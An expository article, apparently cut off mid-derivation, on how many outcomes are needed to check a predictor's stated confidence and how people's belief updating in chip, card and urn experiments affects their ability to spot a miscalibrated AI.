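# How well people can check the calibration of automated predictors' confidence

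## What calibration is and how many outcomes a check needs

Calibration is how closely the confidence given to predictions matches the share of them that turn out right, over many cases. The term applies to people and to machines such as weather models, medical image classifiers and language models, which give some measure of confidence with their output, often a probability. If a model gives 90% confidence to each of a thousand answers and about 900 are right, its confidence is calibrated at that level. If only 800 are right, a user who trusts the 90% will accept about twice as many wrong answers as expected.

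*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) traces the idea of calibration to W. Ernest Cooke, government astronomer for Western Australia, who in 1906 wanted every weather prediction to carry a number for its certainty. By the 1970s weather forecasters were quite well calibrated, while people in most other tasks overestimated how much they knew. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) describes neural networks and language models as particularly prone to overconfidence. Anyone who uses or supervises such a system is a checker, who must judge whether to believe its confidence. How well checkers do this depends on their habits of judgement and on the number of outcomes they see, which sets a mathematical limit on what anyone could learn.

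### The basic terms

A predictor is a system that gives an answer or forecast and indicates how confident it is. Its stated confidence is the probability it reports of being right, and its accuracy is the share of its answers that are right. Suppose four predictors give identical answers to the same 100 questions, getting 45 of the 50 easy questions and 25 of the 50 hard ones right. Each has an accuracy of 70%, and they differ only in their stated confidence.

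| Predictor | Stated confidence, easy questions (90% right) | Stated confidence, hard questions (50% right) | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 100% | 70% | 85% |
| D | 80% | 40% | 60% |

Predictor A is calibrated because its 90% answers are right 90% of the time and its 50% answers are right half the time. Predictor C is overconfident because its stated confidence is higher than its share of right answers, and D is underconfident because its stated confidence is lower. Underconfidence is less common, but *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) includes an example. Its image classifier for white blood cells is right on 94% of images, but the classifier's original probabilities express too little confidence for that accuracy.

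Predictor B is calibrated too, since it attaches 70% to everything and 70% of everything is right. But it lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Suppose a person has time to recheck 50 of the 100 answers. Using A's confidence to choose them, the person rechecks the hard questions and finds 25 of the 30 errors. B's confidence is the same for every answer, so the person has to choose at random and finds 15 errors on average. C and D are miscalibrated, but using their confidence leads to the same 25 errors as using A's. Calibration without information is easy to achieve. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day will be calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

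A single outcome cannot reveal miscalibration unless the predictor claimed certainty. A well-calibrated predictor is wrong on 30% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, so one wrong answer is consistent with good calibration. Foster and Hart (2022) use the example of rain in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*. Tomorrow's weather cannot prove a forecast wrong if the forecast is strictly between 0 and 1, but a long record of such forecasts can. Predictor C gives 100% confidence for fifty answers, so a single error among them would show that this figure was too high, but not whether the right figure was 99% or 60%.

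### Measuring the gap

People usually show calibration with a reliability diagram, also called a calibration curve. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe making one by collecting many predictions with known outcomes, sorting them into groups by stated confidence (everything from 60% to 69% together, say), computing the share right in each group, and plotting it against the group's average stated confidence. A calibrated predictor's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. Predictor C was right 90% of the time at 100% stated confidence and 50% of the time at 70%, so both its points lie below the diagonal. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight published such diagrams of its own record. In one from 2019, which Foster and Hart reproduce, 107,962 forecasts of about 10% came true 9% of the time.

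Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal. Let group $k$ contain $n_k$ of the $N$ answers, with average stated confidence $c_k$ and share right $a_k$. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|a_k - c_k|.$$

For predictor C this is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. For D it is 0.10, and for A and B it is zero. Because the formula takes absolute values, expected calibration error does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues made the same complaint in 1976 about all the measures then available.

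The way predictions are grouped also affects the measured error. Suppose a predictor attaches 80% to the easy questions and 60% to the hard ones, and each figure is off by ten points, in opposite directions. If both go into one wide group, the average confidence is 70%, the share right is 70%, and the measured error is zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that grouping can hide errors in this way. Language models also complicate grouping because they tend to report only a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model since superseded, on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Most of its reports fell on two or three values such as 95 and 100, and changing the number of groups from 10 to 20 moved the calibration error by up to about 13% of its size.

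Small samples also push the measure upwards. If a perfectly calibrated predictor gives 90% confidence to each of ten answers, exactly nine will be right only 39% of the time. Every other result counts as calibration error, so the measured error averages about 0.07 although the true error is zero. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows the effect in a small DeepSeek language model by repeatedly drawing subsets from a pool of 771 test items. The average calibration error was 0.263 with 50 items and 0.240 with 500. The spread between draws fell from 0.038 to 0.008, but draws of 500 from so small a pool overlap heavily, so they vary less than fresh samples would. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), a squared version of the measure has a similar bias, which becomes negligible only when there are few groups relative to the number of cases.

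Calibration error in any version ignores discrimination. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, covers both. It is the average squared distance between stated confidence and outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. In 1973 Allan Murphy split it into three parts, for which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. With $\bar a$ for overall accuracy,

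$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} \;+\; \bar a(1-\bar a).$$

Forecasters call the calibration term "reliability" and the discrimination term "resolution". The remaining term reflects how variable the weather is in meteorology, but for right and wrong answers it depends on the predictor's accuracy. Here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all four predictors. The split is exact when every answer in a group has the same confidence, as in this example.

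| Predictor | ECE | Calibration term | Discrimination term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.170 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.195 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.180 |

Overconfident C scores better than calibrated B, and deserves to, because someone who knows how C is miscalibrated can correct its forecasts. Reading every 100% as 90% and every 70% as 50% turns C's forecasts into A's and lowers C's Brier score by 0.025, which is exactly the calibration term. No relabelling can turn B's forecasts into A's, because B does not distinguish between the questions. Zhu and Ebert state the general rule for weather forecasts: statistical correction can always enforce reliability in principle, but it cannot improve resolution. For a checker, miscalibration is therefore the less serious fault, provided the checker finds out about it.

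### The ideal checker

The ideal checker is a calculation that draws every justified inference from the same outcomes a person saw, so it shows how quickly anyone could detect a fault in a predictor's calibration. This makes it a fair standard for judging people, because someone who fails to spot a fault after ten cases may not have had enough evidence to detect it.

Take a predictor that attaches 90% to every answer, and compare two hypotheses: it is right 90% of the time, as stated, or it is right 80% of the time. An error has probability 0.2 under the 80% hypothesis and 0.1 under the 90% hypothesis, so each error doubles the odds of the 80% hypothesis. A right answer has probabilities 0.8 and 0.9, so each success multiplies those odds by 8/9. After $n$ independent outcomes with $e$ errors,

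$$\text{odds of 80\% against 90\%} = \text{prior odds}\times 2^{e}\times\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{n-e}.$$

Only the numbers of errors and successes matter, so two errors at the start of a run count the same as two at the end. One error outweighs nearly six successes.

If a predictor's accuracy is equally likely to be 80% or 90%, two errors in ten answers shift the odds to 4 × (8/9)⁸, or about 1.6 to 1, in favor of 80%. That is a probability of 61%, hardly better than a guess, even though two in ten is exactly the error rate that the 80% hypothesis predicts. Twenty errors in a hundred, the same proportion, give odds of about 85 to 1. A predictor that is right 90% of the time makes two or more errors in ten answers 26% of the time, and one that is right only 80% of the time makes at most one error 38% of the time, so it is sensible for a person not to read much into two errors in ten.

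A fixed test leads to much the same numbers. The checker decides in advance how many errors will raise the alarm, allowing a 5% risk of a false alarm and asking for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of catching the fault if it exists. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the American standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the approximate formula for a one-sided test. With error rates $p_0 = 0.1$ and $p_1 = 0.2$,

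$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.494+0.337}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 69.$$

The figure of 69 cases is slightly too low because errors come in whole numbers. An alarm at 12 errors out of 69 has a false-alarm rate of 4% and detects the 80% predictor 75% of the time rather than 80%. NIST recommends a correction that adds ten cases. Raising the power from 80% to 90% increases the requirement to 102 cases, or 112 with the correction.

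The size of the gap matters far more than these refinements. By the same formula, telling 90% from 70% takes about 20 outcomes, and telling 90% from 85% takes about 253. High confidence is especially hard to check because errors are rare. Telling 99% from 98%, again a doubling of the error rate, takes nearly 800 outcomes. Gross overconfidence takes very few outcomes to detect. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that optimistic pundits gave 65% to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time. About five such forecasts would be enough to reveal the overconfidence, but these were ten-year forecasts, so checking them could take a decade.

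These figures are a best case because they rest on several assumptions. They count only answers at one level of stated confidence, so a predictor that spreads its answers evenly over ten levels needs about 690 outcomes before each level has 69. They assume that outcomes are independent and that the predictor does not change. They also assume that the checker has a precise alternative to test against, which people seldom have. If the alternative to "90%, as stated" is "some other rate, and every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely", two errors in ten favour the stated 90% by about 2 to 1, and twenty in a hundred count against it by only about 8 to 1. *T-Cal* (2022) poses a more general problem, which is to find, among all tests with a given false-alarm rate, the one that least often misses a predictor whose miscalibration exceeds a set size, whatever shape the miscalibration takes. *Miscalibrated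 AI Improves Human Calibration* gives a rule of thumb for human forecasters, that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more trials. In all these cases only verified outcomes count, so a supervisor who audits a small sample learns no more from it when the total output is large.

### What passing the test proves

With enough outcomes, a checker can catch a miscalibrated predictor, but a good calibration record doesn't prove that the predictor knows anything about what it is predicting. Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can produce forecasts that are sure to be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather turns out to be.

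The forecaster has to randomise. If the method were deterministic, an adversary could work out each forecast in advance and make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%, leaving the forecasts badly calibrated. In a later and simpler method by Foster and Hart, the forecaster tracks how many more rainy days have followed each forecast value than that value implied. If the tally for some value is zero, the forecaster announces that value. Otherwise the forecaster finds two neighbouring values, the lower with too much rain so far and the higher with too little, and chooses between them at random, favouring the one with the smaller discrepancy. For example, if 60% has had two rainy days too many and 70% one too few, the forecaster announces 60% with probability one third and 70% with probability two thirds. Whether or not it rains, the expected effect on the two discrepancies nearly cancels.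 Over time the average error shrinks towards a limit, and using more closely spaced forecast values can make that limit as small as desired. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the procedure only corrects the past record and doesn't predict anything.

According to Foster and Vohra, Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can also pass tests other than calibration by using a randomised method chosen for the test. This holds for any test that reaches a verdict after a finite number of periods and rarely fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. A good calibration record alone is therefore not evidence of expertise.

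Checking calibration is still useful, because the theorem shows only that an ignorant forecaster can pass. A predictor whose 90% answers are right 80% of the time over a long record has failed, and its users need to know that. To pass without knowledge, the forecaster must also see every outcome and adjust its next forecast to it, which a predictor with fixed confidence rules cannot do. Passing this way also does not improve discrimination. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates this with rain that falls every other day. Forecasts of 50% every day and forecasts that correctly alternate between 100% and 0% are both calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0. The paper recommends the Brier score for testing experts. The score is most useful for comparing predictors, because a checker who sees only one cannot tell whether a score of 0.21 reflects ignorance or a hard subject.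 Foster and Vohra add that an ignorant forecaster can pass some quick tests only if it can also factor large numbers, so passing may take far more computation than testing.

### Four tasks for a checker

Researchers studying how people handle a predictor's confidence ask participants for at least four different things, which are easy to confuse. The earlier example of a predictor that gives its predictions 90% confidence but is right 80% of the time can illustrate the differences.

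Noticing miscalibration means judging that stated confidence and the share of right answers differ by more than luck would explain. The figure of 69 outcomes applies to this task, at least when the checker has outcome feedback, meaning they learn after each prediction whether it was right. In an experiment with city photographs, people try to notice miscalibration without this feedback.

Naming the direction of miscalibration means saying whether a predictor is overconfident or underconfident. A person may well sense that the numbers are off without knowing whether they are too high or too low. Expected calibration error has a similar limit, since it measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its sign.

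Correcting for the bias, or mental recalibration, means reading 90% as 80%. To do this, a person needs to know the size of the bias as well as its direction. If the bias varies with the confidence level, as it does for predictor C, they need to know its size at each level.

People act on the correction when they let it change a decision. Suppose rechecking an answer is 15% as bad as accepting a wrong one. The user should then accept answers with more than an 85% chance of being right and recheck the others. The predictor's stated 90% is above that threshold but its true 80% is below it, so the user should recheck. A user who accepts anyway risks over-reliance, which is following advice that is wrong. Rejecting advice that is right is called under-reliance. If rechecking were 30% as bad as accepting a wrong answer, the threshold would be 70%, and even an accurate correction would not change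 the decision. A study that records only decisions can therefore miss a correction that people have made.

People can also correct for an AI's overconfidence without recognizing it. In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, people saw an AI's answer and confidence and judged whether the answer was correct. For an overconfident version of the AI, the best rule was to accept only answers with more than about 75% stated confidence. Following this rule corrects for the overconfidence, but the task didn't require people to say, or even know, that the AI was overconfident. The experiment's benchmark is an observer who knows the AI's pattern from the outset and would judge 97% of its answers correctly, whereas the ideal checker has to learn the pattern from the outcomes.

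People can also keep correcting forecasts that no longer need it. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was not calibrated, so the team placing the orders learned to buy more than it suggested. When a more accurate and calibrated neural network replaced the model, the team kept ordering extra, and the retailer lost money until the team adjusted.

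## How people weigh a run of evidence in coin, urn and regime-change experiments

In the 1960s psychologists began comparing people's judgments with Bayes' rule, which the ideal checker uses to revise probabilities. In tasks with a calculable right answer, participants watched chips, cards or balls being drawn from a container and judged which of two containers with known contents it was. A checker who sees a predictor's hits and misses faces a problem of the same form when judging whether its accuracy is, say, 90% or 80%. But participants in the classic experiments were not judging predictors, so applying the results to checkers is an inference.

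### Conservatism in the bookbag experiments

The psychologist Ward Edwards ran many of the early experiments at the University of Michigan for the US Air Force. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) describes a task that became standard. The experimenter picks one of ten bookbags at random. Each holds 100 poker chips, and the participants know how many of the bags are mostly red, how many are mostly blue, and the ratio of the two colors, for example 70 to 30. The experimenter then draws 20 chips, putting each one back before the next draw, and the participants estimate the probability of each kind of bag after every chip. Five undergraduates judged 24 of these sequences without learning which bag had been picked.

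If both kinds of bag are equally likely at the start and a share $p$ of the chips has the bag's main color, then after $r$ red and $b$ blue chips

$$\frac{P(\text{mostly red})}{P(\text{mostly blue})}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{r-b}.$$

Only the difference between the numbers of red and blue chips matters. With 70-30 bags, 12 red chips and 8 blue ones give odds of (7/3)⁴, about 30 to 1, or a probability of 97%. A difference of nine chips raises the probability above 99.9%. In cases that clear-cut, participants estimated between 80% and 90%.

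Edwards called this pattern conservatism, meaning that people revise their beliefs in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule requires. One participant, looking at chips from a 70-30 bag, gave estimates that would have been correct for a bag with between 51% and 55% of its chips in the main color. Even at 55%, drawing nine more chips of one color than the other justifies a probability of only 86% that it is the main color.

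This conservatism also appeared in a more complicated task with a simulated radar display, four hypotheses and twelve kinds of observation, and it persisted when participants supplied their own figures for how likely each observation was. One possible explanation was that people avoid the ends of a probability scale, where they have no room left to move. To test this, Edwards's group had 15 students answer in different ways. Some divided 100 washers between two pegs to represent probabilities, and others gave odds, either aloud or on a logarithmic scale. Measured in log odds, the students using washers revised their estimates by 14% to 31% of the amount the chips justified. Those giving odds revised theirs by 17% to 76%, which is better but still conservative.

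Phillips and Edwards (1966) added three experiments in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*. Conservatism did not depend on the starting probabilities and stayed constant as data accumulated, but it shrank when each chip carried less information. Edwards had already seen an extreme case of this, in which each observation was nearly worthless as evidence and people's estimates usually became more extreme than Bayes' rule allows.

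A conservative checker would be slow to detect miscalibration. Twenty errors in a hundred answers give an ideal checker odds of 85 to 1 in favor of 80% accuracy over 90%, but someone who extracted a quarter of the evidence from each answer would reach odds of only about 3 to 1. The one-quarter figure comes from experiments with 70-30 bags, though, and a single answer from a predictor usually provides less evidence than a chip from such a bag.

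Edwards's remedy was to have people judge how likely each piece of evidence was under each hypothesis, and have a computer combine those judgements by Bayes' rule. A checker who tallies errors and does the arithmetic on paper divides the work in the same way.

### Strength and weight of evidence

Conservatism seemed to conflict with another well-known finding, that people jump to conclusions from small samples. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed a way to reconcile the two by distinguishing the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, from its weight, meaning how reliable it is. In a run of coin spins, the strength is the proportion of heads and the weight is the number of spins.

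Suppose a coin is biased 3 to 2, but nobody knows whether towards heads or tails. Four heads in five spins is three more heads than tails, so the odds of a bias towards heads are (3/2)³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. Ten heads in seventeen spins is also three more heads than tails, so the probability is the same. People nevertheless find four in five, which is 80% heads, far more convincing than ten in seventeen, which is only 59%.

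A little algebra puts strength and weight on an equal footing. With $n$ spins and $d$ more heads than tails, the log odds are $d\log(3/2)$, which equals $n\times(d/n)\times\log(3/2)$. Taking logarithms once more gives

$$\log(\text{log odds}) = \log n + \log\frac{d}{n} + \text{constant}.$$

A regression of an ideal judge's answers on the two terms would therefore give each a coefficient of 1. People's answers depend too much on $d/n$ and too little on $n$. Massey and Wu (2005) explain in *Detecting Regime Shifts* that this largely resolves the earlier contradiction, because most studies that found conservatism used large samples and most that found hasty conclusions used small ones.

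One can reasonably object to calling this a mistake, because the calculation above holds only if the bias is known to be exactly 3 to 2. If every long-run share of heads from 0 to 100% were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the coin favors heads would be quite different.

| Record | Share of heads | Probability of a bias to heads, if the bias is exactly 3 to 2 | Same, if any bias is equally likely |
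|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 77% | 89% |
| 10 of 17 | 59% | 77% | 76% |
| 32 of 60 | 53% | 84% | 70% |

In the last column, four heads in five really is the most convincing record. A participant who has been told the size of the bias makes an error by ignoring it. Outside the laboratory, people are rarely told the bias, and a habit of looking first at the proportion may work fairly well.

If a predictor is right either 90% or 80% of the time, two errors in the first four answers and five errors in the first 25 give nearly the same odds, about 3 to 1, in favor of 80%. If checkers judge records as people judge coins, the first record will look damning because half the answers are wrong, and the second will look like a minor shortfall. They would also find twenty errors in a hundred less alarming than two in four, although the long record is much stronger evidence. Such checkers would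 be too suspicious (or too trusting) after a handful of answers and would respond too little to a long record that is only slightly off, which is how miscalibration in a good predictor is likely to appear.

### Single hits and misses

In the coin example, the amount of evidence depends on the number of spins and on how much each observation reveals. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, point out that earlier studies with one symmetric signal had never used one weaker than a 60-40 mixture. They suspected that people would overreact, rather than underreact, to weaker signals.

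In their main experiment 500 people recruited online saw a single card from one of two decks. One deck had more spades, the other more diamonds, and the decks were large and awkward in size (337 or 1,665 cards) so that no round number would suggest itself as an answer. The participants knew the composition and gave the probability that the card came from each deck. The researchers measured the strength $S$ of a card as the absolute logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the card is under one deck than under the other. Nearly everyone moved in the right direction. On average they acted as though the strength were

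$$\hat S = 0.88\,S^{0.76}.$$

An exponent below 1 means that people responded to differences in strength, but not fully. They treated very weak cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and very strong cards as about two thirds as informative as they were. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at a mixture of about 64-36. For example, a card that justifies a probability of 88% would move a typical participant to about 82%, while a card that justifies 52.5% would move them to about 54%.

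Augenblick and colleagues' explanation is that people can easily see which deck a card supports but have only a rough idea of how much it should change their estimate, so they shift their guess about its strength towards a middling value. Consistent with this, the effect was larger in earlier rounds and among people whose answers were more erratic. A dislike of answering "50%" cannot explain the effect, since 96% of participants gave that answer when the two decks were identical.

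Basketball fans showed the same pattern when they estimated a team's chance of winning before and after a shot. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when one basket means little, and underreacted in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and in stock options also moved too much when the outcome was still far off. The market evidence is less direct, because nobody knows the correct probability.

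A single right answer or error by a predictor is a signal of this kind, but a lopsided one. When people are judging whether a predictor is 90% or 80% accurate, an error has a strength of 0.69 and a right answer only 0.12. The card experiment had a version with lopsided decks, in which the exponent fell to 0.56 and the constant to 0.84. With those values, the formula gives a perceived strength of 0.68 for an error, which is almost exactly right, and 0.25 for a right answer, which is more than double the true value.

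With these readings, fewer than three right answers would cancel an error, when it should take nearly six. Two errors in ten answers would seem to favor 90% accuracy over 80% by nearly 2 to 1, although they really favor 80% slightly. The checker would be reassured too easily, because right answers are common and each one counts for too much.

That is an extrapolation, and it could fail in at least two ways. It adds up ten separate judgements, but Augenblick and colleagues found that people react less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength. It also assumes that checkers take in every right answer. The theory covers only information that people attend to, and its authors allow that some signals may be too weak for anyone to notice. Participants in the card experiment had to respond to each card, but a busy user may not register the ninth correct answer, and errors would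 then dominate the user's impression instead.

Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, argue that people fail to see how two weak signals of a rare event add up to strong evidence for it. Suppose one predictor in a hundred has a serious fault, and faulty predictors give a certain kind of odd answer ten times as often as sound ones. A single odd answer raises the probability of a fault from 1% to about 9%, low enough that a supervisor could reasonably ignore it. A second, independent odd answer raises it to about 50%.

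### Detecting a hidden change

Unlike coins and bags, predictors often change. A company may replace the model behind a service, or the questions may become harder. The checker then has to tell a real change from a run of bad luck. Massey and Wu studied this problem with two urns, one with mostly red balls and one with mostly blue. Every sequence started with the red urn, and before each draw there was a fixed chance of switching permanently to the blue one. Participants knew that chance (2%, 5%, 10% or 20%) and the mixtures in the urns (60-40, 75-25 or 90-10).

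In one study 40 people at the University of Chicago saw ten balls in each of 18 sequences, and after each ball they gave the probability that the switch had happened. They were paid for accuracy and learned at the end of each sequence whether and when the urn had changed. Massey and Wu expected people to show what they call system neglect, which means responding mainly to the signals they see and too little to the system that produces them. The system here is the mixture of balls in the urns and the chance of a switch. People who neglect it will react less than the ideal when changes are frequent and the balls are informative, and more than the ideal when changes are rare and the balls are uninformative.

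The results followed that pattern. Massey and Wu fitted an adjusted version of Bayes' rule to the answers and found that people treated a ball from the 60-40 urns roughly as if it came from 67-33 urns, and a ball from the 90-10 urns as if it came from 85-15 urns. People also behaved as though rare switches were more frequent than stated and frequent switches less frequent. These biases weakened somewhat after the first few sequences but mostly remained.

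Random error could produce a similar pattern, since someone who should answer 99% has almost no room to err upwards. A further study ruled this out by comparing sequences with nearly the same correct answer. Three red balls followed by three blue ones, from 60-40 urns with a 5% chance of switching, imply a 41% probability that the urn has changed. The sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red implies almost the same probability if the urns are 80-20 and the chance of switching is 15%. The first sequence looks much more like a change. In such matched cases, people gave higher probabilities when the balls suggested a change but the urns' mix and the chance of switching did not, and 29 of the 32 participants showed this tendency in most comparisons.

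Applied to a predictor, the theory concerns how the same errors should be read in different settings. Imagine one that starts out right 90% of the time and may at some point drop to 80%. It gets its first three answers wrong. If the chance of a drop before each answer is $q$, the checker has to add up the ways in which the drop could have come before the first, second or third answer:

$$\text{odds of a drop}=\frac{8q+4q(1-q)+2q(1-q)^2}{(1-q)^3}.$$

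Three errors in a row imply a 23% probability that a predictor has changed if it changes rarely ($q$ at 2%), but 83% if it changes often ($q$ at 20%). A checker prone to system neglect would give estimates too close together for the two predictors, and so would raise false alarms about the stable one and be slow to recognize a change in the unstable one. Massey and Wu told their participants both parameters and still found neglect. A user of a commercial AI model usually knows neither, so the neglect could be worse, but their experiments did not test this.

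People do much better at the simpler task of estimating a current probability. In *The Perception of Probability*, Gallistel and colleagues (2014) had participants watch a long series of outcomes whose hidden probability jumped from time to time without warning. Participants could adjust their estimate after each outcome. Their typical estimates matched the observed proportions over the whole range, and they quickly detected large jumps. They tended to leave an estimate unchanged for a while and then move it in one step, and they sometimes took back an earlier judgment that the probability had changed.

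The two results are compatible because the participants had different tasks. Gallistel's estimated a proportion, while Massey and Wu's had to work out the probability of a hidden event from several given numbers. If that difference carries over, a checker should find it easier to estimate what share of a predictor's recent answers was right than how likely it is that the predictor has become worse. A large fall in accuracy, such as from 90% to 50%, soon shows in the record, while a small one, such as from 90% to 85%, is difficult for any method to detect.

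### The order of hits and misses

The order of a predictor's hits and misses is irrelevant if the predictor does not change, but it still affects people's judgments. People may give too much weight to earlier evidence (primacy) or to later evidence (recency). The best-known account of these effects is Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, place it among models in which people average each new piece of evidence into their current belief, giving early and late pieces different weights.

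A simple averaging rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a checker starts by believing that a predictor is right 90% of the time, and after each answer moves that belief a tenth of the way towards 100% if the answer was right or towards 0% if it was wrong. The belief ends at 88% if two errors come before eight right answers, but at 78% if they come after. Each new answer reduces the weight of all the earlier ones, so the latest count most.

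An ideal checker avoids this by taking smaller and smaller steps. If the initial 90% counts as much as ten answers already seen, the first new answer moves the belief by one eleventh of the distance, the second by one twelfth, and so on. Every answer then has equal influence, and both orders lead to 85%. Primacy results when the steps shrink faster than this, so that later evidence hardly moves the belief.

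Whether people show primacy or recency depends partly on when they answer. Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency when people revise their opinion after every item of mixed evidence, and primacy when they judge a short series of simple items at the end. A user who rates an AI after each answer might therefore be swayed by its latest mistake, while one who rates it only once, after a short trial, might rely on first impressions. If the predictor may have changed, some recency is also correct, because old answers are weaker evidence of its present accuracy.

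### How far the results agree

People distinguished strong from weak evidence less than they should have in Edwards's poker-chip experiments, Augenblick and colleagues' card experiments and Massey and Wu's urn experiments. As a result, they reacted relatively too much to weak evidence and too little to strong. Edwards's early observation that people revise their estimates too far on nearly worthless data fits this pattern. The model in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) likewise predicts overreaction when signals are noisy and the environment is complex.

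The results are less consistent on whether people react too little or too much overall. When Massey and Wu's participants gave probabilities, they underreacted in 11 of 12 conditions. When 50 other students predicted the color of the next ball, they changed their predictions 42% more often than the ideal rule would have. In the noisiest and most stable setting, these students were ready to bet on the new urn when the probability of a switch was only 11%, while in the most informative and unstable setting they held out until it was 90%. The apparent size of people's reactions therefore depends heavily on how they have to respond. Someone checking a predictor could report nearly unchanged trust on a rating scale but switch back and forth between accepting and rejecting its answers.

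The evidence on sample size is also mixed. If people neglect the weight of evidence, they should become more conservative as observations accumulate, but Phillips and Edwards found that conservatism stayed constant as the amount of data increased. In Edwards's radar task, conservatism was much the same whether the data arrived in sequence or all together, so the result probably isn't due to people seeing chips one by one rather than a finished record such as "10 of 17". For checkers, the prediction about long records is therefore less well supported than the prediction about single outcomes.

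According to the more recent theory in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, people who are insensitive to one feature of a problem overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, but this pattern can break down when they are insensitive to several features at once. The pattern may therefore not hold when people judge a predictor, because they have to consider its stated confidence, the number of answers, the difficulty of the questions and the chance that the system has changed.

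Biswas and colleagues ran the nearest test of these ideas on a predictor. Their 240 participants saw after each answer whether a simulated AI was right, then estimated its chance of being right next time. These estimates moved about half as far as Bayes' rule required, given the expectations participants had stated beforehand. Participants were therefore conservative in a task much like Gallistel's, where people tracked a proportion well, though they saw only ten answers on each type of task. The AI attached no confidence to its answers, so participants judged only its accuracy and never had to compare a claim of 90% with the record.

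## Spotting a miscalibrated AI without outcome feedback

Unlike Biswas and colleagues' participants, many users of AI never find out whether its answers were right. Someone who asks an AI which city a photograph shows, and has no other way of checking, sees only an answer and a confidence figure. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) put people in roughly this position and asked them whether the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. When it did not, only about a quarter of them noticed. These participants had very little information to judge by, so the result does not show that people are unable to detect miscalibration.

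### The first city-photo experiment

Li and colleagues recruited 126 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups of 42. Participants had to say whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. After choosing a city, they saw the AI's choice and its confidence, shown as a percentage and as a pointer on a color bar, and then made a final choice. The "AI" was a script with fixed answers. It was right on 70% of the photographs in every group, and only its stated confidence differed. The average confidence was 60% in the underconfident group, 70% in the calibrated group and 80% in the overconfident group, with individual figures within 15 points of their group's average. People working alone got 65.1% of the photographs right, slightly fewer than the AI.

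Participants first worked through ten practice photographs without feedback. In a survey, the researchers then explained what it means for an AI to be unconfident, well-calibrated or overconfident, and asked participants which description fitted the AI they had just worked with. Participants then worked through 30 more photographs, again without feedback, while the researchers measured how they used the AI's advice.

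Twelve of the 42 participants in the underconfident group (28.6%) chose the right description of the AI, as did 11 of the 42 in the overconfident group (26.2%). Random guessing among the three options would produce about 14 correct answers per group. But participants were not simply guessing, since most people in both groups called the AI well-calibrated. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the AI's accuracy, confidence scores or overall capability. Li and colleagues take these results as a sign that people overtrust an AI's stated confidence.

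### What an ideal checker could have found out

An ideal checker needs about 109 outcomes to tell an accuracy of 70% from a stated confidence of 80%, and about 142 to tell it from a stated 60%, by the sample-size formula used earlier. Participants answered the survey after ten cases, without seeing any of the outcomes. An ideal checker's answer in their place would have depended on what it assumed beforehand.

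What participants did have was their own opinion of each photograph, and Li and colleagues expected them to judge the AI by how often it agreed with them. Agreement carries some information, because a person who is usually right will agree more often with an accurate AI than with an inaccurate one. Let $h$ be the participant's accuracy and $a$ the AI's. Suppose that the two err independently and that each wrong answer is equally likely to be either of the two wrong cities. They agree when both are right or when both pick the same wrong city, so

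$$P(\text{agree}) = ha + \frac{(1-h)(1-a)}{2}.$$

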